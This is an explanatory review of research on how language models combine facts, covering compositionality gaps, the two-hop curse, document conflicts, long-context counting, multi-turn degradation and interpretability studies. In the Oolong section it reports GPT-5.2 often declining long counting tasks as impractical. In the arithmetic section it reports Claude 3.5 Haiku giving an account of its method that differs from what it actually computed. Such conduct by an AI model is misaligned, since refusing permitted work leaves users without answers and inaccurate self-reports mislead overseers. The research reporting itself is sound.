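If a model gets single facts right 95% of the time and a question needs six of them, it would answer about 74% of such questions correctly, assuming that its mistakes are independent and that it has no special difficulty in combining facts. A score well below this independence baseline suggests that the model has trouble combining facts. Real mistakes may not be independent. If they always fell on the same questions, the model would answer 95% correctly, and if they never did, it would answer 70% correctly. A score under 70% therefore can't come from mistakes on single facts alone, provided that the model still gets each fact right 95% of the time when it needs all six.

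*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) applies this baseline to pairs of school arithmetic problems in which the answer to the first is a number in the second. If a model solves a share $S_1$ of the first problems and $S_2$ of the second ones when it gets them separately, the gap is

$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

where $S_{\text{comp}}$ is its accuracy on the pairs. A model that solves 90% of each should solve 81% of the pairs, so a score of 60% would mean a gap of −21 points. Cheaper models did about as well as the others on single problems but much worse on pairs. Both problems were short and stood next to each other in the prompt, so the models can hardly have failed to find them.

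### Linking facts from memory

Researchers have mostly measured this fault on facts in a model's memory. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that link two facts about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often answered a separate question about each fact correctly but got the linked question wrong. Press and colleagues measured this with the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both steps correctly on their own.

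Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap again in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, using four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that a park is in. The gap was smaller for larger models in Meta's Llama 3 family, falling from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In the main test, the prompts gave ten solved examples and no description of the task. The model had to work out from pairs such as a park and a city that it should go through the country, so part of the gap may come from misunderstanding the task.

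Other tests avoid that problem by asking full questions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models answered at least 39 of 40 single-step questions but only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that linked them. They typically stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models only on facts they recalled reliably. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters failed on 11% to 17% of 360 short chains of these facts, but Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, failed on none. So not every small model has trouble linking facts it can recall.

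### The two-hop curse

A model may answer a two-step question about real facts correctly because its training text contained the final answer. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) taught models invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in separate training examples, in 30 wordings. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

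All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could state the separate facts. They also did well on questions that required linking them when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 other chains with the linked answers. Researchers call this failure the two-hop curse, where a hop is the step from one fact to the next.

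Llama 3 8B was better at answering questions that linked two facts when those facts appeared together. It could answer some immediately if both facts had been in the same training document, or, without any training on them, if both were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. Balesni and colleagues suggest that learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" prepares a model to produce the word "Hay", while the next step needs Hay as a starting point. When both facts are in the context, attention can access both directly. This is encouraging for grounded answers, which depend on facts in the context.

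In another experiment, only the first fact was invented, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. The model had to name that language's creator from its earlier knowledge. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so the independence baseline is about 64%. It answered roughly 20% of the linked questions correctly without writing out any steps. This is clearly above chance, so the model can link facts internally, but far below the baseline.

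*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that models can still reason in such cases, but that training stores the new fact in a form they can't reason with. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan and then have to name the head of state of that person's country. Three small models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts and already knew 86% to 91% of the second ones, so they would be expected to answer at least 83% of the linked questions if they could combine the two. After ordinary training, they answered about 30% of the 213 questions. Many of the wrong answers gave the intermediate fact, such as "Japan", instead of the final answer.

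Shi then changed the training so that reading a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" a particular person put the model in nearly the same internal state as reading "Japan". Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, compared with 51% to 54% on the same chains with the facts the models originally knew. This supports the view that models can reason but do so unreliably, because removing an obstacle brought out an ability they already had. But even 71% is well below the baseline, so storage doesn't explain the whole loss.

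*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models linked facts reliably when the second step followed the pattern of their training examples, and always failed when it didn't. This result fits the shallow-pattern view better.

Models can also fail to combine two facts when both are in the context. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. A tiny model they trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, but then suddenly reached 100% accuracy, so a model can learn to ignore the distractions.

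Strong models can follow much longer chains when they write out their reasoning. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) gave models 320 shuffled records of past computations and an eight-step task in which each result determined which record to look for next. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol got both the final result and all eight records right 94% of the time. Since $0.94^{1/8} \approx 0.992$, it must have got each step right about 99% of the time. We can therefore infer little from the two-hop curse about a strong model in thinking mode.

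### When documents disagree

Combining passages is harder when they contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 cases of six types. The table explains the types with invented examples from Mira's workplace, and its last column follows the paper's standards for a good answer.

| Type of conflict | Example | What a good answer does |
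|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Two dated editions of the handbook give 25 and 27 days | Uses the edition that applies at the time in question |
| Misinformation | A forged memo contradicts the handbook | Rejects the memo |
| Inferential | Two colleagues use the same rules and reach different totals | Finds the faulty step and gives the correct total |
| Granularity | One page says "over five weeks" and another says "28 days" | Gives both and explains that they are compatible |
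| Perspective | Managers and the union disagree about whether the leave is generous | Sets out both positions without favouring either |
| Ambiguity | Two employees called Mira have different allowances | Points out the shared name and covers both people |

Temporal, misinformation and inferential conflicts have one correct answer, so Yang and colleagues scored them for accuracy. For the other types they measured how evenly the response used the passages. They estimated how much each passage raised the probability of the response, according to a small scoring model, and turned these contributions into shares that sum to one. If $p_1 \le \dots \le p_n$ are the shares of $n$ passages in ascending order, the imbalance is

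$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,p_i$$

The imbalance is 0 when all passages contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. Two passages with shares of 70% and 30% have an imbalance of 0.4. The measure agreed only moderately with human judges, about as well as the judges agreed with each other. In the next table, the temporal, misinformation and inferential columns give the percentage of correct answers. The other columns give the imbalance multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

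| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential | Ambiguity | Granularity | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5 | 51.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.2 | 51.8 | 35.7 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
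| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 38.4 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

The temporal scores are the best evidence of a failure to combine information. GPT-5 got about a third of these cases wrong, even though they had only two or three passages on average, many with explicit dates, so there was little to search through. The inferential scores are harder to interpret because some of those cases are medical diagnoses that would be difficult even without any conflict.

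The misinformation scores may not be a fair measure of grounding. An AI system wrote some of the false passages in the style of scientific evidence, with citations. A reader who has only the passages may be unable to tell which one is false, and the grounded answer is then that they disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest accuracy on these cases, but the passages supported 89.9% of the individual claims in its responses, the highest share of any model. Its errors may have come from the false passages rather than from fabrication.

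All seven models relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage contributed 69% in cases of ambiguity (an equal share would be roughly 34%), 38% for granularity (19%) and 35% for perspective (22%). Shuffling the passages did not remove the preference. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity to make it use the passages more equally, its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, which suggests that the bias was one cause of its mistakes.

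### Counting across a whole text

Some questions depend on nearly every line of the context. Suppose Mira's manager gives the assistant a thousand leave requests and asks which month is most popular. No single request contains the answer, and the assistant can't safely skip any of them.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that require combining information from many parts of a text. Its artificial part, Oolong-synth, joins many short items, such as text messages or app reviews, each with a date and a user number. A model has to sort the items into categories and then answer questions about the totals, for example whether spam was more common before or after a certain date. The realistic part, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of a show in which people play the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its questions cover things like the number of dice rolls, which fans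 of the show had counted by hand.

For numerical answers, a model gets partial credit of

$$0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$$

where $y$ is the true number and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. An answer that is off by one earns 0.75, and one that is off by ten earns about 0.06. The table gives scores out of 100 at different context lengths, in tokens.

| Model | Synth, 8,000 | Synth, 128,000 | Real, 55,000 | Real, 175,000 |
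|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Errors in sorting individual items were not the main problem for four models tested by Bertsch and colleagues. When the researchers wrote the correct category next to each item, the models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Under the independence baseline, a model that sorts each of 1,000 items correctly 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of sorting them all correctly. But its totals would usually be off by only a few, because items wrongly added to a category partly offset items wrongly left out.

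The remaining steps are picking out the relevant items and adding them up. The test doesn't fully separate these steps, but a question about the total number of spam messages involves every item, and each item's category is already given, so a wrong answer comes from the counting. On Oolong-real, GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower on single transcripts when it could retrieve lines over up to five rounds than when it read the full transcripts.

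Many of the lost points came from missing answers. With 256,000 tokens of Oolong-synth, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its token limit while still reasoning on 64% of the questions. GPT-5.2 often declined the task as impractical. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 therefore scored lower because of its refusals, which are less likely to mislead a user than a wrong total stated confidently.

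A model can score higher as a coding agent, which can write programs to do the counting. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results on 199 Oolong-synth questions about texts of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2 out of 100 when it received the whole text at once and 71.8 as a coding agent. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) says that leading models have largely reached the top of RULER but not yet of Oolong-synth.

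A model can also score low on a task with many parts even when it does well on each part. In another of Pham and colleagues' tasks, a model reads 700 memos and must name the 15 that contradict the rest. One memo might say that Ms. Lee teaches a course, and another that she teaches on Monday morning. A third might say that the teacher of that course teaches on Friday afternoon, which contradicts the first two only when they are combined. Reading directly, GPT-5.6-sol named exactly the right 15 in 44% of cases. A model that caught each one 95% of the time and never raised a false alarm would get all 15 right about as often, because $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$.

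### Information given in pieces

People often give a model the facts over several messages, as Mira did with her leave. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this by splitting 600 tasks into pieces. In one task, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other details one message at a time.

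The tasks also included writing code, database queries and summaries. Fifteen models did each task ten times in each of three forms: whole, split into pieces in a single list, and split into pieces spread over a conversation with a simulated user. With the single list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so splitting the tasks had lost little information. In the conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%, even though each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which gave the models an advantage. In a separate test of two models, performance dropped even when the information came in only two messages.

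Laban and colleagues divided the drop into lost ability and lost consistency. If $S$ is the set of a model's ten scores on one task, they defined

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the model's score on a good run. Unreliability, $U$, is the difference between its scores on a good run and a bad one. Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. In the conversations, good and bad runs of the same task were about 50 points apart.

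This fits the view that models can reason but do so unreliably, though the definitions make that result more likely. On a task where answers are only right or wrong, a model that succeeds in five of its ten runs is scored as having perfect aptitude. If it previously succeeded in all ten, the whole drop counts as unreliability.

The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. They filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution, and kept relying on it after later messages showed it was wrong. An assistant that did this would still answer "19 days" after Mira corrected the 9 to 7. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

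In one variation, the user repeated every piece of information in a single message at the end of the conversation, which comes close to separating a failure to combine information from a failure to find it. On four of the kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list alone, 59.1% in the ordinary conversation and 76.6% with the final reminder. The reminder put all the information in the latest message, so the model no longer had to find it in earlier ones. The remaining loss of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, either because of its content or because it made the context longer.

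Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with newer models. When the task was spread over a conversation instead of given whole, scores on a 100-point scale fell by 13.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These drops aren't directly comparable with the older ones. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' test, so some of the apparent progress comes from the new set-up. Within the new test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the best 2026 model, lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o.

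Li and colleagues then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway. In a smaller sample, filler of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect, so the improvement did not come from shortening the conversation.

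Averaged over all models and tasks, removing the early replies raised scores by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average drop. Removing them helped a great deal when the task was to call software tools but hurt when the task was to write code. Early replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses, and an early draft of code may be worth keeping.

When an assistant also has to search for documents, a conversation can interfere with both the search and the answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that spreading a question over several messages lowers scores even without search, and that adding search doesn't remove the loss. Splitting the question also changes which passages the search returns, even though the pieces together mean the same as the original. If the assistant searches the handbook with Mira's last message, "Sorry, it was 7, not 9", it is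 unlikely to find the leave chapter.

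## What happens inside the model

Suppose the assistant tells Mira that she has 19 days of leave left, when the answer is 21. It may have missed her correction from 9 days taken to 7, or it may have picked up the correction and lost it at a later step. Mira can't tell which from the answer, and she couldn't tell how the model reached a correct answer either. Tests with invented facts narrow the possibilities, but they can't show how a model answers questions about real people and places. But researchers can stop a model's calculation partway, read the intermediate numbers, change some of them and see what answer comes out.

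### Reading and changing the internal state

For each token it processes, a model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state at that position. In each layer, the attention heads add to these numbers. Units called neurons, which process each position separately, then add to them as well. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

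Researchers can read the state by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from it, such as the answer to a sum. They can also apply the model's final conversion to the state at a middle layer to see which token is most likely at that point. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) used this second method on 31 models given a false statement about a country's capital. In every model family, the false answer and the memorized one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

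A model may hold information that it doesn't use, so researchers also have to change the state and watch the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on "226 − 68 =" and record the probability of the right answer, 158.
2. Run it on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and save what each component produces.
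3. Run the first sum again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Check how far the probability of 158 has fallen and how far that of 38, the answer to the other sum, has risen.

If $r$ and $r'$ are the two answers, and $P$ and $P^*$ the probabilities before and after the replacement, the component's effect is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

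If the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the two fractions are 2 and 1, and the effect is their average, 1.5. An effect near zero means that the component contributed little to the answer, unless other components made up for the change. Researchers can also disable a component, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads, or steer the model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its state.

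### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a chain of steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

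A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the raw state hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognizable idea, such as Texas. They calculated how strongly the active features affected one another, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph, and their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to build one. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. These combined with "capital" features to activate others that favour the word "Austin".

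The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other states' capitals. The features for producing a capital barely changed. When they suppressed those features instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. Then, in the original Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, so the model must have a step that finds a state's capital. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention,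 and in those cases the inserted place was not a US state, so the step seems to work best for US states.

Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The earlier algebra was based on the assumption that a model either applies the rule or relies on resemblance each time, but here both contributed to a single answer. The swap doesn't show how much each contributed, because the researchers chose how strong to make it.

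Another trace is closer to answering from a document, because the model had to combine several facts in the prompt. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. It asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Together, the facts had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. Features for such disorders had also been active from the start.

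This work may also explain some failures on two-step questions. Lindsey and colleagues cite studies in which a model reached the intermediate fact only in later layers, which could no longer look up the second fact. If the model writes the intermediate fact down, it can use that fact from the first layer when it produces the next token. This may be why models could link invented facts when they wrote out the steps but not when they had to answer at once.

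### Collections of narrow rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two sets of features in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

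Nikankin and colleagues found many more such rules in four open-weight models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of its simple arithmetic. Most responded to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely.

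No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but their effects add up. In an invented example, three rules apply to 226 − 68. One adds 3 to the logit of every number between 150 and 180, another does the same for numbers between 140 and 165, and the third for numbers ending in 8. The answer, 158, fits all three rules and gets 9, while 160 and 168 each fit two and get 6. After softmax, 158 is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as either of them.

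When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The models got some sums wrong because the neurons that applied to those sums together gave the right answer a weaker boost, even though there were slightly more of them than for the sums the models got right. A system like this can get most sums right and still fail on some that look no harder.

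The researchers describe the method as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorization and a proper algorithm. They defined the types of rules themselves, so the categories may reflect human ideas about numbers. The models they studied process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do. A model that processes digits separately might use a different method.

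Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition rules depend on more than surface wording, even if there are many narrow ones instead of one general procedure, as proponents of the shallow-pattern view would expect. The model's features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of the volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model was therefore using the same rule in sums and citations, although the two look nothing alike.

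### Heads that change sides

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied what happens inside models when context conflicts with memory. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the final position to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model answered "Paris", hiding "Rome" made that answer more likely, and hiding "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The model seemed to copy the answer "Rome" from the statement and recall the answer "Paris" from the word "France".

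Jin and colleagues then scored the model's 1,200 attention heads by how much each supported the memorized answer or the one in the prompt. Some heads in the middle and later layers, which they called memory heads, mainly supported the memorized answer. Others, which they called context heads, mainly supported the answer in the prompt. They suggested that the two kinds had mutually exclusive roles. They also tested questions about capitals on eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing the heads that worked against memory raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing the heads that worked against the context raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The method worked less well on some other questions. When GPT-2 XL answered questions about countries, the share of memorized answers rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

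Jin and colleagues also tried prompts that stated both the true capital and a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it. So a model can take its answer from a document and still depend on memory to choose which passage to copy. This may also explain why models are more likely to keep a wrong answer they learned in training when that answer appears in the document.

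In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. Using Google's small Gemma 2B, they compared a single false sentence with a paragraph of false but coherent evidence. The table shows how knocking out each of four influential heads changed the probability of each answer.

| Head removed | One sentence: prompt's answer | One sentence: memorized answer | Paragraph: prompt's answer | Paragraph: memorized answer |
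|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the prompt contained the single sentence, removing any of the four heads made the prompt's answer more likely, so all four looked like memory heads. When it contained the paragraph, removing either of the last two had the opposite effect, so those two looked like context heads. Removing more heads at once could also weaken the effect. With the paragraph in the prompt, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

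Li and colleagues explain the changing roles with a two-layer model that is small enough to analyse mathematically. A head in its second layer can both recall the fact linked to a subject and copy a word from earlier in the prompt. If the prompt triggers both, the model gives the memorized answer when

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

Here $C_2$ is how strongly the head attends to the subject, and $C_4$ is the strength of the stored fact. $C_1$ is how strongly it attends to the word it could copy, and $C_3$ is the strength of copying. The exponentials come from softmax. Copying also depends on the first layer's head. If researchers remove it, the second head stops copying but still recalls facts, so a "context head" turns into a memory head. Li and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training can produce a head with both functions.

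They then adjusted only the heads whose effects were consistent across different kinds of prompt, and ran the model twice to keep the adjustments from interfering with one another. When the prompt contained a misleading paragraph, this raised Gemma's share of correct memorized answers on six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%. Researchers can therefore use attention heads to control which source a model follows, but a head's role depends on the prompt. Jeripity Venkata uses "memory head" and "context head" to name a head's main function, since it may also have others.

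### A direction towards context or memory

All the heads add to the same internal state, so the choice between sources might be easier to find there. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey instructions to ignore the context or to follow only the context. They found a single direction in the state, halfway through the layers, that tracked the instruction. When they deleted the instruction and set the state's position along this direction by hand, the model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The control worked better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt than when it had to use information from the prompt in a further calculation.

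Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for such a direction without training the models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a false passage. If $\bar{h}_{\text{alone}}$ is the average state after the question alone and $\bar{h}_{\text{conflict}}$ the average state after the passage and question, the direction and the adjustment are

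$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{alone}} - \bar{h}_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the context. The researchers made the change at one layer and one token. They learned each model's direction from factual questions with altered passages and used it unchanged on other tasks. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

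| Model | Memorized answers | Passage's answers | Retrieval, false documents | Retrieval, web pages | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 | 33.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 29.2 → 30.5 |
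| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |

The first two result columns show that the same direction can steer a model either way. The results on other tasks are less impressive. The test with false documents has only 100 questions and counts the false answer as correct, so it closely resembles the task the direction came from. On ordinary web pages and instructions about answer format, most gains were between one and three points. Qwen improved much more on one test of facts from long conversations, from 28.2% to 45.4%.

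The paper is also inconsistent about these other tasks. It defines a positive push as one towards memory, but its appendix reports that positive pushes corrected answers that should have followed the context. If this is more than a notation error, something other than a preference for context may have carried over to these tasks.

Part of the direction may reflect only whether any passage comes before the question. Lou and colleagues built comparison directions from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant, and these pointed nearly the same way as the original. On one set of questions, the comparison directions had about four-fifths of the original's effect when used to push the model towards its memory. Their effect was usually smaller on other sets and when used to push the model towards the context.

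Steering also had drawbacks. When there was no conflicting passage, steering towards context made between 8% and 15% of previously correct answers wrong. On another set, it cut the number of valid outputs from 1,047 to 706, while the reported share of answers taken from the passage rose from 27.3% to 43.8%. If those shares count only valid outputs, the number of such answers rose only from about 286 to 309. Steering failed to change some answers. Given the statement that George V Coast is in Africa, a model kept answering "Africa" even when steered strongly towards the memorized answer, Antarctica.

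Other studies suggest that the choice of source involves more than one direction. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) finds that it is easier to make a model copy from the context than recall from memory, and that researchers can direct a model to individual words in the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) cites work in which removing some neurons that suppress copying changed how models handled conflicts.

### From a mechanism to a failure

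The Dallas and preeclampsia traces are stronger evidence than correct answers alone against the strong claim that models use only shallow patterns. If the model had only surface statistics, replacing an internal state for Texas with one for California should not produce Sacramento. The shortcut to Austin and the arithmetic rules, however, support the weak claim that such patterns often influence answers. A movable preference for context or memory is weaker evidence of reasoning, because copying a name from a passage may need very little reasoning. It does show that a model giving one answer often has the other available too, as expected if models reason unreliably.

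Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying traces for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even those traces capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. In another medical example, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared the possible diagnoses. Their substitute model also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why an attention head attends to one passage and not another, which is the main question when a document is long or full of distractors.

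The experiments mostly concern small or older models and very short answers, so they provide little evidence about a leading model of late 2026 that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Outside researchers can steer and patch only open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the tracing method available to them for these models.

A mechanism can also matter in one prompt but not in another. Fouilhé and colleagues found that just rewording the question could change Qwen3-14B's rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. Finding the internal steps that lead a model from Texas to Austin in one sentence therefore doesn't show that it uses similar steps in a differently worded question, or in one it gets wrong.

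To explain a failure, researchers would have to trace what the model computed when it failed. Suppose an assistant answers 28 from the altered handbook, which takes 3 days off Mira's leave after five years, but answers 22 when the same rule appears in a short, plain prompt. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents subtraction in the failed run. If it is missing, the model probably never registered the unusual rule. If it is present, they could strengthen it, and a change in the answer to 22 would suggest that the usual pattern had outweighed it. They could also copy the state over from the successful run, one layer at a time, to find where the two runs diverge.

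## Whether more thinking, better access or newer models remove the failures

Most people can give a model better text, let it reason for longer or switch to a newer version, even though they can't change its internal states. Each remedy also tests the competing views, because it removes a possible cause of the failures. For example, if an error disappears once the model has the right passage, the cause was poor access to the text.

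### Learning from new material

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn something new from their context and use it. Specialists wrote 500 contexts, spending about 20 hours on each one and its tasks. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others are altered versions of real material or come from obscure or very recent sources. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so they can rarely be solved from memory alone.

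Each of the 1,899 tasks includes all the information the model needs, and the average input is only about 10,000 tokens. In one task, the context is a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous goods in gusty wind and demands a command that skips the safety checks. No such command exists, so the model should refuse and write a safe alternative using the commands in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

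Ten models, all in thinking mode, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows six of the models. Its last three columns give the share of failed answers with each fault, and an answer can have more than one fault.

| Model | Tasks solved | Ignored the context | Misused the context | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
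| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The stronger models tended to ignore the context less often than the weaker ones, but they misused it about as often. Better access can't prevent misuse, because a model that misapplies a rule has already found the rule.

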